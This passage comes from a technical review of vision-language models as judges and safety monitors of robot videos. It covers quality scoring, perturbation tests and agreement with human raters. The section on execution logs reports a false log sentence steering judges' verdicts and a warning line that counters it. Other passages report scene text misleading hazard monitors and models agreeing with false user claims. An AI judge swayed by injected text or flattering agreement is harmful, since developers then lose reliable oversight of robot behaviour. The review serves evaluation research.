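Untrained Qwen3-VL-4B did not answer in the required format. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models need training for this task, but they tested only these two small models untrained. Claude's results on RoboGrade, without special training, suggest that large models can do considerably better.

AutoEval-S is the researchers' own version of Qwen3-VL-4B. Like the other models, it receives eight images, but each is a two-by-two mosaic of neighbouring frames, so it receives 32 frames in total. This raised the correlation only slightly, and four-by-four mosaics lowered it to about 0.6 because each frame became too small. Asking for a written explanation also lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's correlation, from 0.78 to 0.64. The best result after extra training for explanations was 0.70.

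AutoEval-S did somewhat worse on 50 recordings in which both the tasks and the arms were unfamiliar. Its correlation with expert grades on these was 0.71, though with so few recordings the true value could easily be between 0.55 and 0.8.

### Telling a policy from a person

The trained models nearly always correctly identified whether a person or a policy was controlling the robot. They may have learned to recognize differences in motion, since policies often move the robot more jerkily. They may also have learned that certain rooms, camera positions or starting poses go with one of the two. AutoEval-S was still right 90% of the time on unfamiliar tasks and arms, which suggests that it did not rely only on familiar settings. Liu and colleagues warn against using the result to verify where a recording came from.

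If policies usually get lower grades than people, a model can improve its correlation with expert grades by recognising that a policy made the recording, without judging how well the task was done. Recognising the source cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so in 98.7% of recordings but had a correlation of only 0.62 with expert grades. Computing the correlation separately for people's and policies' recordings would show how much this recognition matters.

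Grading quality instead of success can change which policy looks better. Liu and colleagues ran five policies 20 times on each of five tasks and graded the videos with AutoEval-S. RDT succeeded in 56% of rollouts and ACT in 40%, but RDT's average grade was 2.43 and ACT's was 3.70. Even if every failed RDT rollout got the minimum grade of 1, its successes averaged only about 3.6 out of 10. RDT may complete tasks but execute them poorly. But these grades come from AutoEval-S, not from experts, so it would be worth having people check RDT's successes before preferring ACT.

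### Quality grades and the model's confidence

A model that cannot grade reliably might still be useful if it could flag uncertain grades for people to check. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VISOR* with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 1,032 simulated videos of four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it in something and putting it on something. Half the videos show failures. The other half show successes that people had graded high, medium or low, with equal numbers of each grade.

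Both models were poor at grading quality. GPT-4.1 gave the right grade in 19% to 48% of cases, depending on the task, and Gemini in 21% to 30%. Moving one object near another was the hardest task for both. (The chance level is unclear. With three equally common grades it would be 33%, but then two of the averages in the paper would have to be identical, and they are not.)

Saurabh and colleagues also measured how far off the answers were. A wrong verdict on success costs 2 points, and each step between failure, low, medium and high costs 1. Calling a failure a high-quality success therefore costs the maximum of 5. GPT-4.1's average ranged from 0.84 to 1.86, and Gemini's from 1.79 to 2.51. The researchers conclude that the models' answers are generally close to the correct grade. That is fair for GPT-4.1 on the "put in" and "put on" tasks, but a judge that answered "failure" every time would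 average

(0 + 4) / 2 = 2.0,

because it would lose nothing on the failures and an average of 4 points on the successes. Gemini did worse than this on three of the four tasks.

The models often missed hesitation, vibration, an unstable grasp or a slight collision. They also tended to judge by the final state and overlook earlier problems, such as a brief loss of control. Either error would make it hard for a model to distinguish the clumsy cup rollout from the tidy one.

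VISOR calculates the models' uncertainty from the probabilities they assign to the possible answers, rather than asking them how sure they are. When grading the "move near" task, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 93%, although only 19% of its grades were right. Gemini's average was above 99.9% on every task. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error ranged from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini. A developer who sent only the uncertain cases to a person for review would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

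Repeating the test gave nearly the same answers, which shows that the models are consistent but not that they are right. Both models date from 2025, and the confidence of newer ones may be more useful. Saurabh and colleagues tried four open-weight models in a small pilot and dropped them because they labeled every video successful, as the untrained InternVL model had.

### Scoring progress over time

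Researchers often train robots on progress scores. These seem to offer more detail than pass or fail, but whether they capture quality depends on what they measure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores a rollout from 1 to 5 by how close its final state is to the goal. Both cup rollouts end with the cup on the shelf, so even a model that applied this scale perfectly would give both a 5. The paper's best model was off by an average of 0.67 points on 2,831 rollouts. In RoboGrade's small ranking test, the same model's correlation with the human ranking was only 0.22 among successful rollouts.

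A score for every moment is more informative. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, use a model to estimate progress throughout the video, from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). They then calculate three quantities from the resulting curve, where P is the highest progress reached:

- path efficiency: P² divided by the sum of all the curve's rises and falls
- regret: the average gap between current progress and the best so far, divided by P
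- stagnation: the share of time steps with almost no change

For successful rollouts, these combine into a quality score:

quality = 0.5 × path efficiency + 0.3 × (1 − regret) + 0.2 × (1 − stagnation)

Suppose the tidy robot's progress rises by 0.2 each second, from 0 to 1. The clumsy robot's progress is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 until it drops the cup. It then stays at 0.2 for three readings, while the robot misses the cup twice, and finally rises through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1. The rises and falls add up to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8, so path efficiency is 1 / 1.8 = 0.56. Regret is 1.4 / 11 = 0.13, and stagnation is 2 / 10 = 0.20. Ignoring the smoothing that the software applies first, the quality score is

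0.5 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.70.

| Scoring rule | Tidy rollout | Clumsy rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Pass | Pass |
| RoboReward (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 |
| RoboGrade (0 to 5) | 5 | 3.5 |
| PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5 quality (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The curve shows the drop and the misses but not the bump. A robot could bump into every object on the shelf and still get a full score if it made steady progress.

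Averaging quality only over successful attempts can also be misleading, because a weak policy may succeed only when the task happens to be easy. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, the policy with the highest quality score in simulation, LDA-1B, succeeded in 2.8% of rollouts. On real robots, the policy with the highest score had a success rate of 0.63%, which probably means a single success. The paper leaves this score out of its real-world comparison for that reason.

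### Missing the moment when things get worse

The quality score works only if the model can detect when progress falls. The first version, *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), tested models on pairs of images from the same rollout. Version 1.5 uses a test called RoboPulse++. People labelled 2,244 segments of 700 rollouts as showing rising or falling progress, and models had to identify the direction from one frame per second.

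The best F1 was 0.92 for rising progress but only 0.63 for falling progress. General VLMs did much worse than models trained to estimate progress. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised 7% to 29% of falling progress, depending on the model and how it received the frames.

The models probably gave many consecutive frames the same score, which counts as a miss whether progress rises or falls. Their low recall on falls therefore does not necessarily mean that they mistook most falls for gains. Their recall was also fairly low on rising progress, while their precision was often high. When the general VLMs received a whole sequence and scored each frame, at least 79% of the falls they reported were real. If the cup drops in half a second and lands close to where it was, two frames taken a second apart may also look much the same.

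Recognising lost progress sometimes requires knowing what happened earlier. If a robot opens a drawer as part of one step and later closes it too early, two neighbouring frames show only a drawer closing. In cases like this, a trained model that compares two observations at a time recognised 41% of falling progress, while another that processes a sequence of frames together recognised 90%. The two models differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a judge of execution quality should receive the whole rollout.

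Training data may also be part of the problem. According to the paper, successful demonstrations provide plenty of examples of rising progress, but it is often unclear how much progress a failed action has lost. If a model mistook the drop in the clumsy cup rollout for a pause, the quality score would be too high.

### What joint and force data add

Video contains most of what people use when they grade a rollout. Liu and colleagues trained AutoEval-S with different inputs and compared its output with the fitted formula. With video alone, the correlation was 0.81. With only a short summary of the joints' speeds and accelerations, which can show that the arm moved jerkily but not that it was carrying the wrong cup, the correlation was 0.54. With both inputs, it was 0.84.

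However, the experts also graded from video, and the researchers fitted the formula's weights to rankings of videos. A grip that was too hard but left no mark would not have changed the grade. The 0.81 therefore shows only that video is nearly enough to predict visible quality, and aspects of quality that video doesn't capture may also matter.

(One result in this comparison is puzzling. A hand-weighted formula without video had a correlation of only 0.36 with the fitted formula, although the paper describes it in much the same way as the one that reached 0.78 with expert grades. The two must differ in some important way.)

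In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ask a VLM only about what the camera can show. The VLM describes each video's smoothness, continuity, progress and "visually observable contact and effort control", then compares two descriptions and picks the better rollout. Comparing rollouts avoids having to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but if a description leaves out a bump, the VLM can't consider it when choosing.

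Other parts of quality need sensors besides cameras. According to *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on industrial robots, contact force shows how stable a grasp is, and vacuum pressure shows whether a suction gripper is about to lose its object. Neither is visible to a camera. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that use touch and force, says that torque sensors in the joints can detect contact anywhere along the arm, even where no camera covers it. However, manufacturers have to build these sensors in, and calculating contact force from their readings requires an accurate model of the arm's weight and motion.

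| Part of quality | What video shows | What other data add |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, drops and retries | Usually enough, if the view is clear | Little |
| Time taken | Enough, if the frames have timestamps | Little |
| Smoothness | Large jerks; fast vibration only at high frame rates | Joint positions and speeds show both |
| Light bumps | Often nothing | Joint torque can show contact along the arm |
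| Strength of the grip | Nothing until the object slips, bends or breaks | Force or touch sensors measure it |
| Hold of a suction gripper | Nothing until the object falls | Vacuum pressure shows how secure it is |

Smoothness can be hard for a VLM to judge from video, even though people can often see that a robot is shaking. Capturing the motion of a gripper that shakes five times a second requires more than ten frames a second, and most of the judges in this section received far fewer. The robot's own joint sensors usually record fast enough, so a developer with those recordings can measure the shaking directly and use the VLM to judge other things, such as whether the robot dropped a cup.

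## Experiments that change the input and keep the behaviour the same

A judge can give the right verdict without relying on what the robot did. It may respond instead to the length of the clip, the wording of the instruction or a line of text beside the frames, and an accuracy score does not reveal this. Researchers can test for it by changing one of these and keeping the behaviour the same. If the verdict changes, it depended at least partly on what they changed.

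Such a test needs a control, because a VLM may give a different answer when it gets exactly the same request twice. The useful measure is therefore a difference:

effect = share of verdicts that flip after the change − share that flip after a neutral change.

The converse test changes one visible detail that decides the correct answer, so the verdict should change too. A judge has to pass both kinds of test, because always answering "failure" is enough to keep the verdict stable and guessing is enough to change it often.

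| What the researcher changes | What a sound verdict does |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same request again) | Stays the same |
| The wording of the instruction, but not its meaning | Stays the same |
| A false sentence beside the frames | Stays the same |
| The order of the frames, from forward to reversed | Switches from "losing progress" to "making progress", or back |
| The whole video, which becomes black | Becomes "cannot tell" |
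| One decisive object or event | Follows the change |

### A log line beside the frames

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested whether a single sentence could change a judge's verdict. They drew 240 video segments from RoboPulse++, 120 in which people had marked progress as rising and 120 in which they had marked it as falling. Three judges received the robot's instruction and up to 12 frames, and classified the robot as getting closer to its goal or further away.

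The judges then answered again with one extra sentence in their input, presented as part of the robot's execution log (the record its control software keeps). One version was a claim that the robot was advancing the task, and the neutral version described how the camera had recorded the frames.

The segments contain an unintended clue. Of the 120 rising segments, 97 come from the very start of an episode, compared with only 3 of the 120 falling ones, and the length of a segment is also related to its label. A judge that answered "rising" for every opening segment and "falling" for the rest would be right on

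(97 + 117) / 240 = 89%

of the segments without following any motion. The judges' accuracy on the frames alone was between about 82% and 92%, so it is poor evidence that they had followed the motion either.

Zhao and Yang therefore also showed each segment in reverse. Reversal turns a loss of progress into a gain but keeps the clip's frames and length the same. A judge that goes by length gives the same answer both ways. For the main comparison, Zhao and Yang counted only the falling segments that a judge called "falling" when played forward and "rising" when played in reverse. Roughly 80% to 90% of the judges' correct "falling" verdicts passed this check, so most of them did not depend on length alone.

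The next table shows how many of these correct verdicts changed to "rising".

| Judge | Segments | After the progress claim | After the neutral sentence | After the same request again | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 35.2 points |

The control matters most for Gemini. Without it, 16 flips in 95 would look like a 17% effect, but almost half as many verdicts flipped after a sentence about camera frames. (Some flips are inevitable here, because the count includes only segments the judge had already got right, so a second answer can't be an improvement.)

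On the 56 segments that passed the check for all three judges, the effect fell to 1.8 points for Gemini, 16.1 for Qwen and 21.4 for GPT. These are probably the clearest segments, which would mean the text has more influence when the visual evidence is weaker. But GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate as Gemini on the frames alone, and the log influenced it much more, so a judge that scores well without the log can still be influenced by it.

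The opposite claim, that the robot was losing ground, had an even larger effect, reducing correct "rising" verdicts by 12.5 points for Gemini, 38.0 for Qwen and 56.3 for GPT. A false report of trouble could therefore cause a judge to reject good recordings.

### A one-line warning

Zhao and Yang then added a line saying that the log might be inaccurate and the judge should go by the frames. This cut GPT-6.1 Sol's flips from 32 to 1 out of 91. In a separate run on all 240 segments, Qwen's accuracy with a false log rose from 58% to 81% on falling segments and from 44% to 82% on rising ones. Gemini's rose from 73% to 91% on falling segments and from 83% to 94% on rising ones.

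The warning also made true logs less useful. On falling segments, a true log raised Gemini's accuracy by 11.7 points without the warning but lowered it by 1.7 points with it. A longer prompt asked the judge to describe what had changed and to use the log only where it matched the frames. With this prompt, Gemini kept about half of the benefit from true logs and still scored 88% and 90% with false ones. Qwen, however, scored only 56% on falling segments with a false log. Leaving the log out is simpler for developers who don't need it, and Zhao and Yang recommend this for anything the judge is supposed to determine from the frames.

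The logs in this experiment are artificial, and nobody has measured how often judges in real use receive such text. Most of the robot judges that Zhao and Yang cite receive only the instruction and the images. But a log can be false by accident, since control software that infers success from the gripper's commands can report a completed placement after the object has slipped out.

A user's claim can have a similar effect. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) paired videos of everyday activities with false statements from a user who claimed to be a video expert. People rejected 89.6% of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, which Sethuraman and colleagues describe as worse than chance. All the scored statements were false, so a model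 that rejected everything would score 100%. Gemini's high score therefore doesn't show that it can tell true statements from false ones, although the low scores do show a strong tendency to agree with the user.

### Whether models notice that a video runs backwards

In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs whether a video was running forward or backward. They used 212 three-second clips, each played in both directions, of events such as falling, spreading, cutting and building. People were right 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 61.1%, and most open-weight models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

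Many models favoured "forward". GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips. Missing frames can't be the main cause, because GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% at 2 frames per second and 60.6% with all 30. Training two small models on up to 5,000 labelled examples reduced the bias but left their accuracy at about 50%.

People have the same bias to a lesser degree. In the earlier experiment that supplied the clips, they misjudged 39% of reversed clips and 9% of forward ones. Matta and colleagues then removed clips of back-and-forth motion, such as waving, which people also find hard to judge. This makes the test a fairer measure of whether models understand time, but also widens the gap between people and models.

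*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found a similar bias in descriptions of 95 clips that were already reversed. For six of seven models, the wrong answers tended to match what the clip would show if played forward. For example, models described a building as under construction when a reversed construction time-lapse showed it coming down. The study also found that models can process reversed footage as long as the frames and timestamps run in the same direction. A developer who reverses a clip should therefore give the frames new timestamps.

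These results and the judges' success on Zhao and Yang's reversed segments come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. A judge can rate progress correctly without noticing that the video is reversed. If a block slides away from a tray in the original, the reversed clip looks like an ordinary approach, and "rising" is the correct answer. The judges were also about a year newer than the models that Matta and colleagues tested.

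### Shuffled, masked and blank video

Shuffling the frames is a milder test than reversing them. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) asks each question with the frames in order, with the same frames shuffled and with no frames at all. Its measure of order sensitivity is

order sensitivity = accuracy with ordered frames − accuracy with shuffled frames.

A value near zero means the correct order gave the model no net advantage. This is not always a fault, because one clear frame may be enough to show that a red block ended up in the wrong bowl, wherever that frame appears in the sequence. But the frames of a robot dropping a cup can look much like those of a robot picking it up, so a judge with zero order sensitivity on such clips can't be telling the two apart. The measure can also hide changes, because questions a model gets right only with the frames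 in order cancel out those it gets right only with the frames shuffled.

Sethuraman and colleagues asked models about the order of steps in cooking videos but replaced every frame with a black image, so the right answer was that there was nothing to judge. People always recognised this. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 9.3% of cases with ten-second videos, and GPT-5-nano in 56.8%. Otherwise the models mostly chose an order that would be normal for the recipe. A robot developer could easily run the same check, and a judge that passes black clips as successes would probably also pass recordings from a failed camera.

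In another of their tests, each frame showed only narrow strips covering about a fifth of the scene, and the following frames showed the rest. A robot's arm can similarly hide different parts of an object from one moment to the next. People still correctly answered 92% to 97% of the questions they had got right on the original videos. On questions about time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. Some of that drop may be due to caution, because the models could answer that they couldn't tell. But when Sethuraman and colleagues put the same partial frames side by side in one image, most of the loss disappeared, so the models had trouble combining information across frames.

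Whether a better prompt can help depends on where the model loses the information. To locate the loss, Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For camera movement, a classifier reading the vision encoder's output was only 39.3% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing, and classifiers reading later stages did no better. A prompt cannot restore information that the encoder never captured. For reversed events, the classifier could recover the direction from the encoder's output, but accuracy fell to chance in the last layers of the language model. A prompt may help with that kind of error. Prompting clearly helped in Zhao and Yang's experiment, where the judges had given the right answer from the frames before they received the log.

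### The same robot, a different wording

Every judge needs an instruction that describes the task, and the same task can be described in many ways. "Put the cup on the shelf" and "the cup should end up on the shelf" should get the same verdict. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verdicts stayed the same when the instruction was reworded. It used 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked rewordings, about nine per recording. Some rewordings changed individual words, some changed the grammar, and others switched between describing an action and describing a goal.

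Rewording alone could change the progress score substantially and even change a verdict from failure to success. Verdicts became less stable as the new wording moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned explicitly before answering were reliably more stable.

The harm from a judge's sensitivity to wording depends on how a developer uses the scores. If the developer compares two policies on the same task and always gives the judge the same instruction, a wording that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. But if a training set mixes instructions from many people, the same behaviour could earn a high reward under one wording and a low reward under another.

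Jeung and colleagues found that models trained to score robot recordings were much more stable. This stability is useful, but it doesn't make them more accurate. A model that gave every recording the same score would be unaffected by any rewording, and all five specialist detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they came from. Training for stability may still help. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models for text to give similar scores to paraphrases, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy from altered inputs on one difficult set of questions. The method may not work as well for video.

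In *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark set in simple grid worlds, verdicts on success are reported to be sensitive to harmless changes besides wording, namely the order of the evidence and the way the software draws the scene. The benchmark also tests changes that should affect the verdict, by providing two altered versions of each recorded run, one that lacks the decisive cue and one in which events go differently.

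### Changing the one detail that matters

Panpatil, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSafetyBench*, apply the converse test to danger. They tested ten VLMs as live monitors on 1,200 scenarios shown from a robot's point of view and labelled every half second. In 800 of the scenarios, the monitor has to judge the physical situation, which may be routine, harmless but suspicious, obviously hazardous, or hazardous only because of the context. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) gives an example of a harmless but suspicious sight, a red costume at an emergency scene that someone might mistake for blood.

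The scenarios come in nearly identical versions that differ in one visible cue, which determines whether there is any danger. If a monitor flagged 90% of the hazardous versions and 85% of the harmless ones, the cue would raise the flag rate by only 5 percentage points, and the 90% figure alone would overstate how well the monitor recognizes danger. HomeSafe-Bench lacks this comparison because every video in it contains a hazard.

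The models reliably recognised videos that contained a hazard, but often missed the specific hazardous moments, especially when the danger depended on context. Classifying a whole video is easier because a single alarm, even at the wrong time, can be enough to get it right. A monitor that has to stop a robot must pick the right moments from the 20 half-second moments in a ten-second clip. The matched versions also showed that models that seemed cautious were often raising alarms indiscriminately.

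The other 400 scenarios contain a sign, sticker or label, and each misleading sign has a truthful counterpart. All ten models performed worse with the misleading signs. So text in the scene can affect a verdict, as text in the prompt can, but a developer can't remove it by shortening the prompt.

Zhao and Yang describe the *EgoSafetyBench* footage as generated. Generating video makes it easier to produce two scenes that differ in only one way, but the timing of events may be slightly wrong, which matters when the labels are half a second apart.

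Results for individual moments and whole events can also differ in real recordings. The three small models that Farooq and colleagues tested recognised almost none of the unsafe frames, yet several set-ups warned before a large share of the unsafe events. Farooq and colleagues suggest that fast camera motion, blur or a blocked view may make the final moment the hardest to classify. Some warnings may also have come by chance, because a model gets many opportunities to warn before each event, as with the overlapping windows in HomeSafe-Bench. Counting the warnings in uneventful stretches of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

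### Consistency in the newest models

Many of these experiments used models from 2025 or fast, cheap models from 2026. The best evidence on the consistency of the strongest models of late 2026 comes from text and still images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

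*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. All five could answer every group correctly when they needed only one success in several tries, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

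Part of the drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The results also overstate how often current models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This fits Matta and colleagues' finding that more reasoning did not help models recognise reversed video. The weaker models in the exam were far less consistent, and one had a gap of 80 points between occasional and consistent success. Robot developers often choose smaller models as judges because running large ones on thousands of recordings is expensive, so the 85.8% for the top five is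 probably too optimistic for many judges in use. None of the exam questions involves video, where a judge also has to follow events from frame to frame.

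## How far the models agree with human raters

A model can give the same verdict on a video every time, even if most people would reject that verdict. Comparing its verdicts with those of human raters can reveal this, but the result depends on how researchers measure agreement and how well the raters agree with each other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters watch 100 clips. Each marks 10 as unsafe, and 5 of those are the same clips. They agree on 5 unsafe clips and 85 safe ones, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each picked 10 clips at random would also agree most of the time:

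chance agreement = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

When danger is rare, raw agreement can be high even between raters who disagree about which clips are unsafe, because both call nearly all the clips safe. A model that never flagged anything would agree with either rater on 90% of these clips, but its kappa would be 0. If each rater had marked half of the clips unsafe and they had still agreed on 90%, their kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from two sets of clips are therefore hard to compare if danger is much more common in one of them.

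### Where human annotators differ

In HomeSafe-Bench, the set of household accidents, 238 of the 438 videos (54%) needed new labels because the two annotators had chosen different categories or marked a key moment at times too far apart. The categories included the type of danger, its severity and whether the video was valid. Pu and colleagues report the concordance between the annotators' times on 235 videos. Concordance is 1 if the times are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if one annotator is consistently later than the other.

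| Moment | Concordance | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intent onset | 0.45 | 1.09 s |
| Intervention deadline | 0.80 | 0.62 s |
| Point of no return | 0.77 | 0.80 s |
| Impact | 0.40 | 1.94 s |
| End of the action | 0.61 | 1.33 s |

Pu and colleagues call the agreement strong, which is fair for the deadline and the point of no return but not for the onset or the impact. The onset matters a lot because it separates a premature warning from a well-timed one. The new labels fix which time counts as the onset, but they don't make the onset any easier to identify.

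(One detail is puzzling. The deadline is by definition 0.2 seconds before the point of no return, so the annotators should differ by exactly the same amount on both. Perhaps they marked some deadlines by eye.)

How well people agree with each other also depends on the question. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), a study of images of driving scenes, the human annotators had a kappa of 0.93 on whether there was a stop sign, 0.69 on how dense the traffic was and only 0.33 on visibility at the junction. If a model disagreed with one annotator about visibility, that would be weak evidence that the model was wrong, because another person would often disagree with that annotator too.

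### A check that reads the simulator

The automatic safety check in *SafeStage* matched human labels on 240 simulated rollouts with an F1 of 97.3%. The check reads the simulator's records of where objects are, what they touch or rest on, and how fast things move, rather than using a VLM to judge video. The human reviewers watched video without knowing the check's verdicts.

The published precision and recall are enough to work out the number of rollouts behind each score, and from those the kappas:

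| When the hazard arises | Unsafe according to reviewers | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves the target | 73 of 80 | 98.7% | 0.82 |
| During the task | 55 of 80 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| After completion | 34 of 80 | 95.7% | 0.92 |
| All three | 162 of 240 | 97.3% | 0.91 |

F1 and kappa rank the three stages in opposite orders. In the first stage, nearly every rollout was unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time would give an F1 of 95%. The reviewers called only seven of those rollouts safe, and the check flagged two of them. Even so, the overall kappa of 0.91 is very high.

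Like RoboGrade's 80% agreement with reviewers, this result measures agreement between people and a formula, so it is not evidence that VLMs can detect unsafe behaviour. It does suggest that the video usually shows enough to identify a violation. The reviewers had the safety rule for each task and recognised nearly all the violations from rendered footage, so if a VLM failed with the same rule and footage, the cause would probably be the model rather than the video.

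*SafeStage* warns that people may miss brief contacts, and the disagreements fit that warning. The check flagged seven rollouts that the reviewers called safe and missed only two that they called unsafe, though nine cases are too few to prove anything. The check also ignores contacts that are below 0.1 newtons or don't last for several frames. If people miss the shortest contacts too, they will agree with the check on those rollouts whether or not the contacts mattered.

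### Judges chosen because they agree with each other

Some studies compare VLMs with other VLMs instead of with people. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares several world models, networks that generate video of what would happen if a robot took certain actions. Researchers can use them to test a policy without a robot. Generated video comes with no record of whether the task succeeded, so the study used VLMs to judge success.

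Three open-weight VLMs scored every rollout, using the same 16 frames and the same prompt. The researchers kept the pair with the highest kappa, InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.6-27B, and counted a rollout as a success only if both passed it. They describe the pair's agreement as moderate. This fits their counts for five of the larger world models, which imply that the two judges agreed on 74% of 800 rollouts, with a kappa of about 0.48.

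Much of that agreement is about which tasks are easy. Both judges passed about 92% of rollouts on the simplest tasks, and both failed every attempt to stack a block on two cubes. Each combination of task and world model had eight rollouts. If each judge's passes had been shuffled at random within each group of eight, the two would still have agreed on 69% of rollouts. Their actual agreement on which attempts had succeeded was only slightly higher.

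On some of the other tasks, the judges differed widely. The table shows how many of 40 rollouts each one passed.

| Task | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40 | 40 |
| Close a box flap | 7 | 27 |
| Put a banana in a pot or pan | 24 | 9 |
| Pour almonds into a pot | 16 | 3 |
| Turn a lever | 9 | 0 |

Across all 20 tasks, the two judges ranked the five world models in nearly opposite orders. The model Qwen passed most often (89 of 160 rollouts) was the one InternVL passed least often (68 of 160). Some of this is noise, but a researcher using only Qwen could have chosen a different world model than a researcher using only InternVL.

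Perfect agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts are successes, and judges A and B both pass the same 20 failures but judge the other 80 rollouts correctly. The kappa between A and B is 1. Judge C gets every rollout right but agrees with each of them on only 80% of rollouts, for a kappa of 0.60, so a researcher who keeps the two judges that agree best would discard C.

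The best judges in RoboGrade were wrong on many of the same severe-harm clips. Shared errors like these are likely because VLMs are often trained on similar data. The judges also received the same frames, so they all miss a decisive moment that falls between two frames. Requiring two judges to agree removes false passes that only one of them makes, but not the ones they share.

Nilaksh and colleagues do not report checking their VLM judges against people. They acknowledge that the judges may be biased, and they report several measures without a VLM that support the main trend.

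A similar problem can arise even when the reference answers come from people. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) tests whether a model's explanation of a driving hazard agrees with an expert's, but it uses another VLM, Qwen-VL-max, to check whether the two agree. If that VLM counts vague explanations as matches too often, the reported agreement will be too high.

### People and models on the same driving clips

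*Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with human risk ratings. It gave six recent models and three human raters the same frames. The 820 test windows, each 5 seconds long with 31 frames, came from 180 real clips, mostly dashcam footage. For each window, people and models decided whether to warn at the last frame and rated the current risk from 0 (none) to 4 (critical).

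Pairs of raters agreed on 81.9% of the warnings. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.63. The raters gave the same risk level only 58.7% of the time. Most differences were probably small, because a measure that gives partial credit for neighbouring levels was 0.75.

In clips with an accident, human raters warned in 25% of windows that ended one second before the annotated start of the danger, 56% of those that ended half a second after it, and 84% of those that ended half a second before the accident. Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of the windows that ended before the danger began, more than twice the raters' rate. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned in only 19% of the windows that ended just before the accident.

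Vasileva also measured how often the risk rating was higher just after the danger began than just before, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.50. The three human raters scored 0.68, 0.76 and 0.77, an average of 0.73. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.68 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.67, about the same as the lowest-scoring rater, and the other four models scored between 0.56 and 0.60. When the three raters' ratings were averaged before scoring, their score rose to 0.82, well above the best models.

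The annotated start of the danger is a questionable standard. In 29% of the dashcam clips, at least two of the three raters warned before it. Some of these early warnings reflect general caution, since the raters also gave early warnings in 10% of the clips without any hazard. A benchmark that treats the annotated start as exact would count many of these human warnings as premature. The 29% figure also depends heavily on how many raters must warn early. At least one did in 52% of the dashcam clips, but all three did in only 14%.

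Some models agreed with themselves less than people agreed with each other. When the models received 801 of the windows a second time, GPT-6 Astra's two sets of warnings had a kappa of 0.93, but GLM-5.3-Flash had 0.54 and Nemotron 0.51. (Nemotron rarely warns, which tends to lower its kappa.)

A smaller test used kappa to measure agreement between each model and one person. It used software to erase the road user responsible for the accident from 100 clips. An observer who had not rated the earlier clips then watched the last window before the accident. The observer gave a warning in 19 clips, including 13 in which the software had failed to remove the road user. The raw agreement in the table is calculated from the published counts.

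| Judge | Warnings | Shared with the observer | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 14 | 86% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23 | 14 | 86% | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 21 | 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
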